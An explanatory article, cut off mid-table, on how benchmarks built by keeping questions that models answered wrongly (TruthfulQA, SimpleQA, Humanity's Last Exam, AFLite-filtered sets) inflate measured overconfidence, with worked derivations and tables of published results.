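# How adversarially collected factuality benchmarks bias the measured calibration of language models

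## What calibration is and why the choice of questions matters

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a language model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. This is useful because language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. A reader who doesn't know whether an answer is right can use a well-calibrated model's confidence to decide whether to look it up.

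Researchers measure calibration on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Several well-known factual benchmarks consist of questions that were first tried on strong models and kept because the models tended to get them wrong. Models usually look overconfident on such sets, meaning that they are right less often than their confidence implies. Some of this overconfidence may be a real defect of the models, and some may come from how the questions were selected, since collecting a model's mistakes lowers its accuracy on the set whether or not its confidence was sound beforehand. The published figures alone do not show how much each contributes.

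A definition in common use is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. Their example is a batch of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. In symbols:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

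The probability here is taken over a distribution of questions and their correct answers. This distribution is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the formula. Changing the questions can change the left-hand side even if the model stays the same.

Calibration is also different from knowledge. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and says "25%" every time is perfectly calibrated.

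### Getting a confidence out of a chat model

A classifier produces a probability with every prediction, but a chat model produces text, so obtaining its confidence takes extra work. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can sometimes read its confidence directly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using the probabilities their models assigned to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. Two other methods need only the model's answers, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used both in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.

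One way is to ask the model. Wei and colleagues prompted for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, and the number the model gives is its *stated confidence*. This number is easy to collect, but it is generated like any other text and has its own patterns. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models questions about life expectancy. Among the six that their makers do not market as reasoning models, 91.4% of the stated confidences were multiples of 5%, and people round their confidence in much the same way.

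The other method is to repeat the question. Wei and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary between runs. They then counted how often the most common answer came up. If 80 of the 100 runs name the same person, the *answer frequency* is 80%, and in a calibrated model about 80% of the answers with that frequency are right. Wei and colleagues compared answers by matching strings of text, which can count "Washington" and "George Washington" as different answers and so understate the frequency. A more serious limitation is that a model that has learned a falsehood from its training text may repeat it in all 100 runs, giving a wrong answer a frequency of 100%.

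Whichever method supplies the confidences, researchers usually plot the result with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. They sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and draw one point for each group. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, y = x. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because the answers in that group were right less often than their confidence implied, and a point above it indicates underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out a limitation of most published plots of this kind, which do not show how many answers each group contains. A point far from the diagonal may therefore rest on a handful of answers or on most of the data.

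### Three numbers from one table

Papers usually reduce the plot to a single number, which can be calculated in several ways. Suppose a model answers two sets of twenty questions, A and B. In each set it states 40% confidence on five answers, 60% on another five and 80% on the remaining ten.

| Stated confidence | Answers in each set | Right in set A | Right in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
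| 60% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 3 (60%) |
| 80% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 10 (100%) |
| Mean 65% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |

Write *n* for the number of answers in a set and *n<sub>k</sub>* for the number in group *k*, with acc<sub>k</sub> for the group's accuracy and conf<sub>k</sub> for its mean confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence, in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

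$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\right|$$

In set A the gaps are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers (a quarter, a quarter and a half) gives an ECE of 5 + 0 + 10 = 15 points.

The *root-mean-square calibration error* (RMS) squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives large gaps more influence:

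$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left(\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\right)^2}$$

For set A this is the square root of 100 + 0 + 200, or 17.3 points. Kadavath and colleagues call this version better motivated theoretically, though less common. The appendix to *AugMix* (2019) gives one reason to prefer it, which is that its square is one of two parts that add up to the Brier score, a long-established measure of forecasts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the root-mean-square version, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof tasks in theoretical computer science, follows it.

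*Overconfidence* needs no groups. Michael and colleagues take it over from psychology as the mean confidence on a question set minus the accuracy on that set:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Set A gives 65 − 50 = +15 points.

Set B has the same gaps in the opposite direction. Its ECE is again 15 points and its RMS error again 17.3, but its overconfidence is 65 − 80 = −15, so the model is *under*confident there. Someone who saw only the two error figures could not tell the sets apart. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is 100%, the worst possible, while a model that is always wrong and always states 0% has a calibration error of zero. A high calibration error is therefore weak evidence of confident falsehood without the accuracy or the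 sign of the gap.

The overconfidence figure can also understate miscalibration, because gaps of opposite sign cancel. If the 40% row came from set B and the other two rows from set A, the ECE and the RMS error would stay at 15 and 17.3, but the overconfidence would shrink to +5. For any one grouping of the answers, the size of the overconfidence cannot exceed the ECE, and the ECE cannot exceed the RMS error, which helps a little when a paper reports only one of the three.

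The two error measures also depend on how the researcher forms the groups. Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, *AugMix* uses groups of 100 predictions, and Michael and colleagues used ten equal intervals plus an eleventh group for answers with exactly 100% confidence. Small differences between figures from different papers therefore mean little, even when the questions are comparable.

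### The same model on another set of questions

When sets A and B are combined, four of the ten answers at 40% confidence are right, as are six of the ten at 60% and sixteen of the twenty at 80%. The model is perfectly calibrated on the forty questions together, and all three measures are zero. Yet it is overconfident by 15 points on set A alone and underconfident by 15 points on set B alone. The model did nothing different in the two sets, but set A holds more of the questions it got wrong.

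Calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions, which is essential to interpreting a benchmark. The statement "GPT-4o is overconfident" is incomplete without specifying the questions.

The calibration of real models varies much more between question sets than in the toy example. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a mean confidence of 79% on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. It got 93% of them right, so it was underconfident by about 14 points. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school entrance test, its mean confidence was 86% and its accuracy 36%, an overconfidence of about 50 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 4 points on the life-expectancy questions and 39 on the logic puzzles. The logic figures are based on only 86 questions, but chance can't explain gaps this large.

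Unlike in the toy example, nobody selected the logic puzzles based on GPT-4o's failures. A model aware of its limits would have stated less confidence on them, but GPT-4o stated more. Calibration can therefore vary with the question set either because the model fails to notice difficulty or because the questions were sorted by outcome, as in sets A and B. A single calibration figure does not show which is the cause.

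Models can also err toward underconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, to predict before answering a question whether it would get it right. The predictions were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions, but on arithmetic, programming and a word-prediction task they were often badly off, and mostly too low.

Users would like to know how well a model is calibrated in *typical use*, on the questions people actually ask it and in the proportions they ask them. A benchmark measures this only if its questions resemble those questions in the ways that affect accuracy and confidence. One way to ensure this would be *representative sampling*, which means drawing questions at random from a defined population, regardless of whether anyone gets them wrong. Many benchmark makers have had good reasons to choose questions differently.

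### Why benchmark makers discard the questions that models get right

The main reason is that the older question sets became too easy. Phan and colleagues point to scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects that was once hard for language models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes TriviaQA, from 2017, and the similar Natural Questions, from 2019, as saturated. On a saturated set, models bunch near the top. Two models that score 96% and 97% on a thousand questions differ by ten answers, and some of the remaining errors may be faults in the answer key. Such a set is also of little use for studying overconfidence, because measuring how often a model is wrong at 90% confidence requires a fair number of wrong answers.

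Testing each question on a model is a more reliable way to find hard questions than asking experts for them. The questions that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for models, and experts can misjudge which ones a model will get wrong. Testing also costs little compared with expert review, and it saves reviewers from spending time on questions that are too easy.

The *source pool* is all the questions written or gathered before any are discarded. A *filter model* is a model whose answers decide whether a question stays. An *error filter* is a rule that keeps a question only if the filter models' answers to it were wholly or partly wrong. *Adversarial collection* covers both using an error filter and writing questions to make a particular model fail. Benchmark makers also filter by topic, length or clarity, which may incidentally change a model's accuracy, but an error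 filter acts directly on accuracy, one of the two quantities that calibration compares.

Three benchmarks built in this way supply much of the evidence.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin and colleagues wanted to expose models' tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, so they dropped draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly and used that experience to write more.

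SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, consists of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The question writers looked at answers from OpenAI's models and kept a question only if at least one of those answers was wrong.

Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in over a hundred subjects. Most of the questions are at graduate level or on very specialised topics. A human expert reviewed each question only after several of the strongest models of the time had failed to answer it correctly.

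## What keeping only wrongly answered questions does to accuracy and calibration, derived

The effect of an error filter is easiest to see on a perfectly calibrated model. In a hypothetical source pool of 1,000 questions, the model states 90% confidence on 800 and gets 720 of them right. It states 40% confidence on the other 200 and gets 80 right.

| Stated confidence | Questions in the pool | Right (discarded) | Wrong (kept) |
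|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Mean 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

A benchmark maker who uses this model as the filter model keeps the 200 questions it got wrong. Suppose the model then gives the same answers, with the same confidence, on the finished benchmark. Its accuracy is 0. Its mean confidence is 60%, since 80 of the kept answers carry 90% confidence and 120 carry 40%. Overconfidence and the expected calibration error have both risen from 0 to 60 points, and the RMS error is about 65 points:

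$$\sqrt{\tfrac{80}{200}\times 0.9^2+\tfrac{120}{200}\times 0.4^2}=\sqrt{0.42}\approx 0.65$$

As with sets A and B, the two parts of the pool show opposite errors. The model answered all 800 discarded questions correctly with a mean confidence of 85%, so it was underconfident on them by 15 points.

The filter also changed the mix of confidence levels. It kept only a tenth of the questions answered at 90% confidence but three fifths of those answered at 40%, so mean confidence fell from 80% to 60%. This drop correctly reflects that the kept questions were riskier than average, but the imaginary model still looks badly overconfident because its accuracy fell by 80 points and its confidence by only 20.

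### Why a fresh run does better

A model scores exactly zero only if it gets every question wrong again, and chat models often vary their answers from run to run. When Phan and colleagues ran their filter models on the finished Humanity's Last Exam, the four in their main results table scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. They attribute the non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

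This is regression to the mean. The student with the worst mark in a class will probably do somewhat better on the next test, because the bad mark was partly bad luck, which doesn't carry over. Similarly, some questions pass an error filter because the model happened to answer them wrong once.

The size of the recovery depends on how much of the failure was due to chance. Let *t* be the probability that the model answers a question correctly on any one run. A question whose answer it has firmly learned has a *t* near 1, and one on which it always repeats a falsehood has a *t* of 0. If the model is calibrated on the source pool, the mean of *t* over all the pool's questions on which it states confidence *c* is *c*, though *t* for individual questions can be far above or below *c*.

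The filter runs the model once and keeps a question if the answer is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *t*. The chance that a question passes the filter and that the model then gets it right on a fresh run is *t*(1 − *t*). Dividing the mean of this product by the mean chance of passing gives the accuracy on the kept questions:

$$\text{accuracy on a fresh run}=\frac{E[t(1-t)\mid c]}{E[1-t\mid c]}=\frac{c-E[t^2\mid c]}{1-c}$$

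The mean of *t*² equals *c*² plus the variance of *t*, which measures how much the questions at this confidence level differ from one another. Substituting this gives

$$\text{accuracy on a fresh run}=c-\frac{\text{Var}(t\mid c)}{1-c}$$

For example, suppose a model states 80% on a hundred questions. On half of them it is always right, and on the other half it is right 60% of the time. The mean of *t* is 0.8 and its variance is 0.04, so the formula gives 0.8 − 0.04/0.2 = 0.6. The result equals 0.6 because only questions with *t* = 0.6 can pass the filter.

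If the model's answers are fixed, every *t* is either 0 or 1. The variance then takes its largest possible value, *c*(1 − *c*), and the accuracy is 0, as in the table above. If instead every question at confidence *c* has *t* = *c*, the variance is 0, the accuracy stays at *c*, and the filter causes no bias. Wrong answers are then due to chance, so the questions that pass the filter are no harder than those that don't.

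The formula becomes simpler if *r* stands for the variance as a fraction of its largest possible value:

$$r=\frac{\text{Var}(t\mid c)}{c(1-c)},\qquad \text{accuracy on a fresh run}=c\,(1-r)$$

This *r* is also the correlation between two runs of the model on the same questions, with right answers scored as 1 and wrong ones as 0. If *r* is 0.5 at both confidence levels of the imaginary 1,000 questions, the model gets 45% of the kept questions right where it states 90% confidence and 20% where it states 40%. Overall, it gets 30% of them right with a mean confidence of 60%. Its overconfidence is 30 points and its RMS error 32, half of what they were with fixed answers. The calibration plot still slopes upward, because the model's more confident answers are right more often, but it lies well below the diagonal.

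The formula needs a small change when confidence is measured by answer frequency, but the bias remains even if the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a model's most common answer comes up in 80% of runs on each of a hundred questions and is right on 80 of them, as calibration requires. The filter runs the model once more and keeps the questions it answers wrongly. On the 80 questions where the most common answer is right, the model answers wrongly a fifth of the time, so 16 are kept. On the other 20, it can be right in at most a fifth of its runs, so between 16 and 20 are kept. The most common answer is therefore right on 16 of the 32 to 36 kept questions, or 44% to 50%, compared with the 80% expected from its frequency.

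### Stricter and more lenient filters

Benchmark makers don't all require exactly one wrong answer. To compare their rules, *t* needs a definite distribution, and the Beta distribution is a convenient choice. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a density proportional to

$$t^{\,a-1}(1-t)^{\,b-1}$$

Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which has to equal *c*. If the sum *s* = *a* + *b* is large, all the questions have a *t* close to *c*, and if it is small, most have a *t* near 0 or 1. The correlation between runs is *r* = 1/(*s* + 1).

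A rule that requires *k* wrong answers in *k* runs keeps a question with probability (1 − *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Multiplying the density by this factor gives another Beta distribution, with *b* + *k* in place of *b*. Its mean is the accuracy on a fresh run:

$$\frac{a}{a+b+k}=\frac{c\,s}{s+k}$$

At *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 1, requiring one wrong answer lowers accuracy to 0.8/2 = 40%, and requiring four lowers it to 0.8/5 = 16%.

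Other rules ask only for at least one wrong answer in four, as Wei and colleagues did for SimpleQA. Such a rule discards a question only if all four answers are right, so it keeps it with probability 1 − *t*⁴. Accuracy on a fresh run is then

$$\frac{E[t]-E[t^5]}{1-E[t^4]}=\frac{0.800-0.613}{1-0.638}\approx 0.52$$

The lenient rule does less damage because it keeps many questions that the model usually gets right. It keeps 36% of the questions at this confidence level, compared with 20% when the rule requires one wrong answer and 7% when it requires four. The next table gives the accuracy for three degrees of persistence in a hypothetical model that states 80% confidence on every question and was right 80% of the time before filtering.

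| Correlation between runs (*r*) | At least one of four wrong | One run wrong | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (*s* = 4) | 69% | 64% | 40% |
| 0.5 (*s* = 1) | 52% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.8 (*s* = 0.25) | 27% | 16% | 5% |

The four answers here all come from one model. With four different models the result also depends on how far their errors coincide.

The available measurements suggest that real models are closest to the rows in the bottom half of the table, though none gives *r* directly for factual questions at a fixed confidence. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models give yes-or-no verdicts on four kinds of material, including 400 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. They sampled each model three times at a temperature of 0.7. The latent correlation between runs of the same model had a median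 of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Latent correlations estimate how closely the tendencies behind the verdicts agree, and they are usually higher than *r*. For a model that is right half the time, a latent correlation of 0.84 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.63. Approving or rejecting a finished answer also leaves less room for variation than writing one.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) gives indirect evidence from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If a model had the same chance of success on every question, the expected share of wrong majorities under repeated sampling would be at most 0.6% in three of the four experiments and 8.8% in the fourth. The observed shares were 42% to 60%, so *t* varies a great deal between questions. Some of this variation will show up in the model's confidence, and only the rest contributes to Var(*t*|*c*).

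### Testing a model that was not the filter

Most models tested on a benchmark had no part in building it. The filter still affects their results if they tend to fail on the same questions as the filter model.

Call the filter model A and the tested model B, and take the questions on which B states confidence *c*. B is calibrated on the source pool, so it gets a share *c* of them right. Let *p* be the share that A gets right. The share that both get right is *pc* + Cov, where the covariance is positive if the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. The filter keeps the share 1 − *p* that A got wrong, and B is right on *c* − (*pc* + Cov) of these. Dividing one by the other gives

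$$\text{accuracy of B}=\frac{c-pc-\text{Cov}}{1-p}=c-\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{A right},\,\text{B right}\mid c)}{1-P(\text{A right}\mid c)}$$

Suppose B answers 100 questions with a stated confidence of 80% and gets 80 right, while A gets 70 right. If the models' results are uncorrelated, both are right on 56 questions. B then gets 24 of the 30 questions that A missed, or 80%, and stays calibrated on the filtered set. If the correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.092, and both models are right on about 65.2 questions. B then gets only about 14.8 of the 30, so its accuracy is 49% at a stated confidence of 80%, even though B's answers weren't used to choose the questions.

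The single-model formula is the special case where A and B are two runs of one model, so the covariance is the variance of *t*. The general formula also covers a model that states a different confidence each time it answers.

The condition "given *c*" matters because B may give lower confidence on questions that are hard for both models. Difficulty already reflected in B's confidence doesn't bias its calibration. The bias comes from causes of error that the two models share and that B's confidence doesn't reflect, such as a popular falsehood in the training text of both.

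### How far the errors of current models coincide

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly to learn whether a panel of models is more reliable than one. For the formula above, the useful measure is the ordinary correlation between two models' results, with each answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen models from nine families, ranging from the strongest available to cheap ones. The mean correlation between pairs of models was 0.46 on a mixture of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different ones, at 0.53 against 0.46 on the mixture and 0.40 against 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. This is a single-author company preprint, but an independent study found a similar figure on another task.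 *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found a mean correlation of 0.39, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60.

The strongest models seem to be more alike in their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, had a mean correlation of 0.56 on one set of answer pairs and 0.60 on another. On the first set, the correlation between the errors of strong models and those of five small open-weight models was only 0.07.

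The last column below applies these correlations to the example of model B, which answered 80% of the questions correctly before filtering. The accuracies in that column are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Models and task | Measured correlation | B's accuracy at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and small open-weight models, choosing the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 76% |
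| Fifteen models, MMLU-Pro (Chen) | 0.38 | 57% |
| Nine models, sentence inference (Kohli) | 0.39 | 56% |
| Fifteen models, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 52% |
| Three strong models, choosing the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 46% |

On these figures, a filter would lower a similar model's accuracy by about 25 to 35 points at this confidence level, and a very different model's by only a few. A benchmark may therefore be less biased against models much stronger than its filter models, provided they make different errors. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), reports a corresponding pattern in filtering experiments, where scores generally fell but fell most for models built on the same base as the filter model.

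The table probably overstates the effect, because the correlations pool questions of all confidence levels. Two models will look correlated just because both find easy questions easy, and B's confidence should already reflect much of that shared difficulty, though how much is unknown. Some evidence suggests that visible difficulty accounts for only a small part of the shared errors. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among a hundred human annotators. Grouping the items by this measure explained about 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each item, the correlation among the strong models stayed almost the same on one set and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Neither adjustment is equivalent to holding a model's own stated confidence fixed.

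Other published measures of similarity can't go into the formula. Latent correlations are too high. For 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, Chen got a latent correlation of 0.78 and an ordinary one of 0.53. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a mean correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasts, but it compares the sizes of numerical errors, not right and wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. The rate was 60% on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on another, where it would give 13%. It was higher for more accurate models. A shared wrong answer suggests a shared misconception, which is the kind of error that a model's confidence is unlikely to reflect. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred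 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and corrected for the wrong answers that most models tend to choose on a given question. The remaining agreement averaged roughly 0.09 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so much of the overlap seems to come from wrong answers that models in general tend to choose.

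There is less evidence for short factual questions. *HalluScore* (2026) reports how often pairs of models gave false answers to the same questions. The overlap was 70% for two Qwen models and 66% for two DeepSeek models, but often below 35% between GPT-5 and the others. Overlap rises when models make more errors overall, so GPT-5's low overlap partly reflects its accuracy.

Pairwise correlations also don't fully predict the effect of filters that require several models to fail, like the one for Humanity's Last Exam. All 67 of Chen's models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The ratio between these rates is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but such a filter probably leaves more questions that nearly every model fails than one would expect from the pairwise correlations.

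### Calibration error when almost every answer is wrong

A strict filter can push accuracy so low that the RMS calibration error no longer measures what its name implies. If every group of answers has an accuracy of 0, the accuracy drops out of the formula:

$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(0-\text{conf}_k)^2}=\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\text{conf}_k^2}$$

The calibration error is then the root mean square of the stated confidences. In the opening example, the root mean square of the kept 90s and 40s is 65 points. A few right answers change the error only slightly. With an accuracy of 3% at both confidence levels, it would be 62 points.

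For example, Phan and colleagues report that GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and an RMS calibration error of 89 points at the launch of Humanity's Last Exam. However the right answers were distributed, these figures imply that the root mean square of its stated confidences was roughly 87% to 92%. The calibration error therefore mostly reflects GPT-4o's stated confidence of about 90% on these questions. Two models with near-zero accuracy will rank on such a measure by how high a confidence they state.

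Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognise their uncertainty on questions this hard and state low confidence. This is reasonable to the extent that the questions look hard, and a model could take the graduate level of many of them as a warning. But a question's appearance doesn't fully reveal whether earlier models failed on it. In the imaginary pool, the 80 kept questions at 90% confidence need not look any different from the 720 discarded ones. To be calibrated on the benchmark, the model would have to know about the filter and lower its confidence to *c*(1 − *r*), and it would then be underconfident on the source pool.

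### What the derivation assumes

The formulas assume that the fresh run uses the same model under the same conditions, and that the two runs are independent given the question. A new prompt or a search tool can change *t*. The formulas also assume that the error filter is the only selection, but in practice reviewers discard questions for other reasons, and contributors rewrite a question after seeing a model answer it. Finally, they assume that the answer key is correct. A question with a wrong key has a *t* near 0 for any model that knows the subject, so it tends to pass every error filter. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) traces some of the unanimous errors of 37 models to flaws in the test.

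The derivation's most important assumption is that the model was calibrated on the source pool, which the derivation can't establish for any real model. Suppose two models each state 80% confidence on a filtered set and get 40% right. The first was right 80% of the time on the source pool, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs, so filtering reduced its accuracy to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 40%. The second was right only 50% of the time on the source pool, with a correlation of 0.2, so its accuracy fell to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 40%. The filter accounts for all 40 points of the first model's overconfidence but only 10 of the second's. Their benchmark results are identical, so distinguishing them would require their answers on the source pool.

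However, the size of the pool can sometimes rule out calibration. A calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, so for every kept question at 90%, the pool must contain about ten questions answered at 90%. In general, a kept question at confidence *c* requires about 1/(1 − *c*) questions at that confidence. A calibrated filter model's mean confidence on the kept questions therefore cannot exceed the share of the pool that the filter discarded, apart from chance variation. In the opening example, the mean was 60% and the discarded share was 80%, which is within this limit.

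For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the model test, so around 81% were discarded. GPT-4o was one of the filter models, and its root mean square of about 90% suggests a mean confidence in the high 80s, unless its confidences were split between very high and very low values. This is above the 81% limit, so GPT-4o was probably overconfident on the submitted questions even before filtering. The inference is rough because human reviewers chose the final 2,500 questions from the 13,000 and may have favoured ones on which GPT-4o was unusually confident. The submissions were also not ordinary questions, since the people who wrote them were trying to defeat the models.

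## Experiments that filter questions by model errors

The derivation shows which way an error filter moves accuracy, but only experiments can show how far it moves on real questions. The most direct experiments score the same models on a question set with and without the filter. In the largest of these, Phang and colleagues (2021) tested 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the biggest less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The exact scores are out of date, but the design is still useful because each of the 18 models was used in turn as the filter model.

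### Eighteen filter models

The experiment used four existing test sets. MNLI and SNLI consist of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Phang and colleagues filtered them with AFLite, an algorithm that other researchers had devised to strip easy examples out of datasets. On MNLI it works as follows:

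1. Train the filter model briefly on 10% of the training examples, then use it to turn every sentence pair into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 50,000 training examples at random and train a weak classifier on their lists of numbers. Have it label the other training examples and all the test questions. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. For each test question, work out the share of the 64 classifiers that chose the right label, and discard the question if the share is 75% or more.
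4. Discard the most predictable training examples by the same threshold, up to 10,000 of them, and start again with what is left. Stop when a round discards fewer than 10,000.

A question therefore stays in the test set only if at least 17 of the 64 classifiers get it wrong in each round. Since all 64 use the same filter model's numbers, they resemble repeated runs of one model more than independent models. The model copies evaluated on the final test had separate, fuller training, so none was tested on questions it had filtered.

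On the unfiltered MNLI questions, most models scored between 80% and 90%, and the best scored 90.8%. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three labels. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, and most models stayed well above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because the models were weaker on these tests to begin with, so the classifiers recognised fewer questions as easy.

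The study did not record confidence. A classifier whose confidence stayed at 90% while its accuracy fell to 45% would have become overconfident by 45 points, but some of the surviving questions must have been recognizably hard, and the models were presumably less confident on those. The accuracy figures don't show how far confidence would have fallen along with accuracy.

Stronger filter models generally produced harder question sets, but the weakest models did slightly better on three of the four tests as the filter model became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be because weak models rely on crude shortcuts. A weak filter model would keep the questions on which those shortcuts fail, whereas a strong one would answer many of them correctly and discard them. This explanation fits the low correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of strong and small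 models.

The filter also changed the models' ranking. To see whether it was unfair to particular models, Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the questions that its own base model had filtered. Nearly every model fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. Some of the other changes in rank are probably noise. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed further apart, the stronger models still tended to rank above the weaker ones.

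Some of the surviving questions may have no clear answer. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and the answer key follows the majority. On the full MNLI test, 88.5% of the individual labels matched the key, compared with 73.2% for items that survived the strongest filter and 90.6% for items discarded in the first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the contested items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The distinction matters for calibration because a model that confidently gives the correct answer to a mislabelled item is scored as confidently wrong.

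### Questions written to defeat a model

AFLite only removes questions from an existing set. For other datasets, people try to make a model fail by writing new questions while it answers them. People wrote the sentence pairs in ANLI (2020) this way over three rounds, the first against BERT-Large and the other two against the stronger RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues trained their models on MNLI and SNLI and then tested them on ANLI. About half scored at chance on the first round, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better than chance on the later rounds.

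RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the rounds written against it. Random guessing would get about a third of these questions right, so a lower score means the model was biased toward wrong labels. It was repeating many of the mistakes for which the writers had kept the questions. The tested copy had been trained differently from the one the writers wrote against, so these errors were persistent and not just bad luck on one run.

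The results were similar but milder for AdversarialQA, a set of reading comprehension questions that people wrote against three models in turn. Questions written against stronger models were harder for all the tested models. Only two of the three targeted models were among the 18 tested, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how much more this kind of writing lowers the targeted model's score than other models' scores.

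### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions

TruthfulQA allows a similar comparison on factual questions, because Lin and colleagues filtered only part of it. They kept 437 questions that GPT-3-175B, the largest version of GPT-3, did not consistently answer correctly when they sampled several answers to each. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

Human graders gave each answer a truth score from 0 to 1, with 0.9 for "mostly true", for example. Lin and colleagues report the average score on all 817 questions and on the 380 unfiltered ones, from which the average on the 437 filtered questions follows:

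$$\text{filtered}=\frac{817\times\text{all}-380\times\text{unfiltered}}{437}$$

The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model | All 817 | 380 unfiltered | 437 filtered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 33.0 | 37.8 | 28.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 30.9 | 31.6 | 30.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 23.6 | 25.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 175B (filter model) | 20.9 | 28.4 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 38.5 | 38.4 | 38.6 | −0.2 |
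| GPT-J 6B | 26.1 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.3 | 29.8 | 28.9 | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 38.6 | 37.5 | 39.6 | −2.1 |

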